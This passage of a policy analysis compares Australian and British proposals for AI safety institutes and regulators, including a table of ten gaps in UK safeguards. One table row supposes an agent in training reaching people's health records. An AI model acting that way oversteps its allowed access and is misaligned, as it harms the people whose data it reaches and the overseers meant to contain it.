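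The boldest proposal is to place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. This could help consumers more than early access to a model. An embedded evaluator might see complaints about a new voice feature, the company's own tests on teenagers' accounts, or a discussion about whether to delay a release, while an outside evaluator sees only the model's replies. However, evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what is safe, so rotating them between companies would help.

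Most frontier companies train their models outside Australia. The committee suggests that these companies could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes and related organisations. This would save a small institute from repeating expensive tests. Singapore's and South Korea's results on the safety of AI agents agreed closely, which suggests that one country can sometimes rely on another's tests.

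But the foreign institute would decide what to test. If Australia accepted an American evaluation that covered only national security, it would learn nothing about harm to children, even if Australian law treated that as a serious risk. The American institute's annual budget is also only about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Australia might therefore depend mostly on the UK institute, whose expertise Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to other countries. The UK institute in turn depends on American companies and the US government. Australia could reduce the risk of gaps in testing by publishing a list of the harms that a foreign test must cover to be accepted.

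The committee did address some consumer products, asking the government to consider how general-purpose chatbots that give legal advice, financial advice or mental health support fit alongside the regulated professions. Psychologists in Australia must register and can lose the right to practise, while a chatbot that offers similar support needs no registration.

### The British committee's ten gaps

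The Commons committee reported on 18 November 2026, eight days after Australia announced its plan. Like the Australian government, it wants a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, that regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

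Its evidence included companies' assurances that they would not release unsafe models. But the companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. The table lists the ten gaps that the committee found in British safeguards, with an example of how each could affect consumers and a comparison with Australia's plan. The consumer examples are only illustrations, since the committee was writing about frontier AI.

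| Gap in the UK | How it could affect a consumer | Would Australia's six duties fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Nobody has decided how much dependence in a 15-year-old is too much | No |
| No legal power to gain access to models | A developer refuses to let evaluators test a new voice assistant | Yes |
| No independent check of safety claims | "Safe for teenagers" rests on the company's own tests | Yes |
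| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | An agent in training reaches people's health records | Yes |
| No safety evidence required before release | Children get a new memory feature before any outsider has examined it | Unclear |
| No compulsory incident reporting | A company learns that its chatbot encouraged self-harm and tells nobody | Yes, if the law counts this as an incident |
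| No power to restrict or stop a release | A chatbot stays on sale while the company disputes a test | Not announced |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Copies of a model that makes sexual deepfakes stay in circulation | Not announced |
| Weak liability and redress | A family can't tell which company in the supply chain to sue | No, though the digital duty of care lets people sue |
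| Weak protection for whistleblowers | An employee who knows of a dangerous feature can't afford to speak out | Not announced |

Australia's duties would fill four or five of the ten gaps, mostly those about access and information. They would do less about what happens once a regulator has the information. If the government learns that a chatbot is dangerous, consumers are safer only if someone can then make the company change it.

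The committee doubts that any single type of law would be enough and proposes five approaches that would work together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm and the digital rights would probably help consumers most, since they could cover products that cause harm even when nobody misuses them. The committee also calls for a strategy that explains how existing and new laws fit together, which Fraser found missing from Australia's priorities.

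In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had proposed a single independent body with a wider remit, which would oversee AI companies, monitor harms, impose sanctions and serve as the central contact for anyone with concerns about AI. A parent would find this more useful than a regulator for frontier developers, because she would know where to complain. The body would also be much bigger, and it is close to the single AI regulator that Harper opposes.

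The government hasn't committed to either design. In a letter to the Commons committee's chair, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" and to look at how companies report serious incidents. "There is no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers," said Nuala Polo, who leads UK policy work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research organisation. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* also quotes her warning that the reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as operators of essential services. 10 Downing Street was still offering companies independent evaluation by the UK institute on 1 December, but not requiring them to accept it.

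### Would powers end companies' cooperation?

Companies now give institutes more than any law requires, including models without safeguards and their engineers' time. If a bad result could lead to a fine, lawyers might review every message and the company might hand over only what the law required. Institutes could therefore learn less if they had legal powers.

Supporters of legal powers reply that the law would set a minimum, which matters most for companies that do not cooperate today. Voluntary testing covers only the developers that agree to it, and these may be the more careful ones. Some of this cooperation may also depend on the prospect of regulation. Narayan said in August that he would consider compulsory testing if it became necessary, which gives companies a reason to keep the voluntary system working.

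Keeping the institute separate from the regulator should help, but only partly. In Australia the institute would assess models for the regulator, so a company would know that any fault it found could soon lead to a penalty. To address this, the joint committee proposes barring regulators from basing penalties on reports of potential unauthorised activity that the law requires companies to make. Regulators could still investigate and impose penalties based on evidence they found themselves.

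That is a better compromise than the American bill, which would stop agencies from using anything a company had shared to regulate that company. But if the only record of how a chatbot treated a child were in the company's own incident report, the company might escape a penalty. The law could reduce this problem by protecting the report but still letting regulators demand the underlying chats.

### Would powers compromise the science?

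If an institute both tests AI products and enforces the law, its evaluators may feel pressure to sound more certain than they are, because enforcement officers have to decide whether a company broke the law even when the results are uncertain. Evaluators may also avoid questions whose answers would force an unpopular decision. Companies would have more reason to dispute the results in court, and evaluators would spend time defending old tests instead of running new ones.

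This is a good argument for the separation that Australia and the Commons committee propose, but a weaker one against having powers at all, because an institute without powers can be compromised in other ways. An institute that needs a company's permission to test the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The American institute has no enforcement powers, yet its official role as industry's main contact in the US government could make it reluctant to embarrass a company. An institute with a legal right to test could publish an unwelcome result without fear of losing access.

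The EU's provision for independent experts offers some protection where one body does both jobs. An institute could also publish its method before a test and let another country's institute try to reproduce its most important results.

For consumer products, the best arrangement is probably to give the government a legal right to examine the finished product and its safety records. The institute would do the technical work, and a regulator would decide what to do about the findings. Sector regulators already have many of the enforcement powers they need, but they often lack early access and people who can interpret what they find.

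The same companies now deal with both the EU and the UK, so researchers could test the fear that legal powers make companies less cooperative. They could compare how long before release each evaluator received a model, whether it came without safeguards, how often companies refused, and how many faults they fixed. The fear would look justified if companies gave the UK institute a model three weeks before release but gave the EU AI Office only documents. The case for legal powers would look stronger if the EU got equally good access, including from companies that had refused the UK institute.

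The comparison would also be flawed, because a company might cooperate with Britain to avoid a European-style law there, and that motive would disappear if Britain passed one. Evidence from a country that switched from voluntary to compulsory testing would be more convincing, and Australia may become the first example. The Australian institute would need to start recording refusals, delays and fixes now, before the law takes effect, to have a baseline.

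Independence is harder to measure, but one sign would be whether an institute kept publishing unwelcome results about large companies after the law changed. Another would be whether its results still matched those of institutes without enforcement duties when they tested the same models. For consumers, the most useful figure would be how long known product faults stay unfixed under each system.
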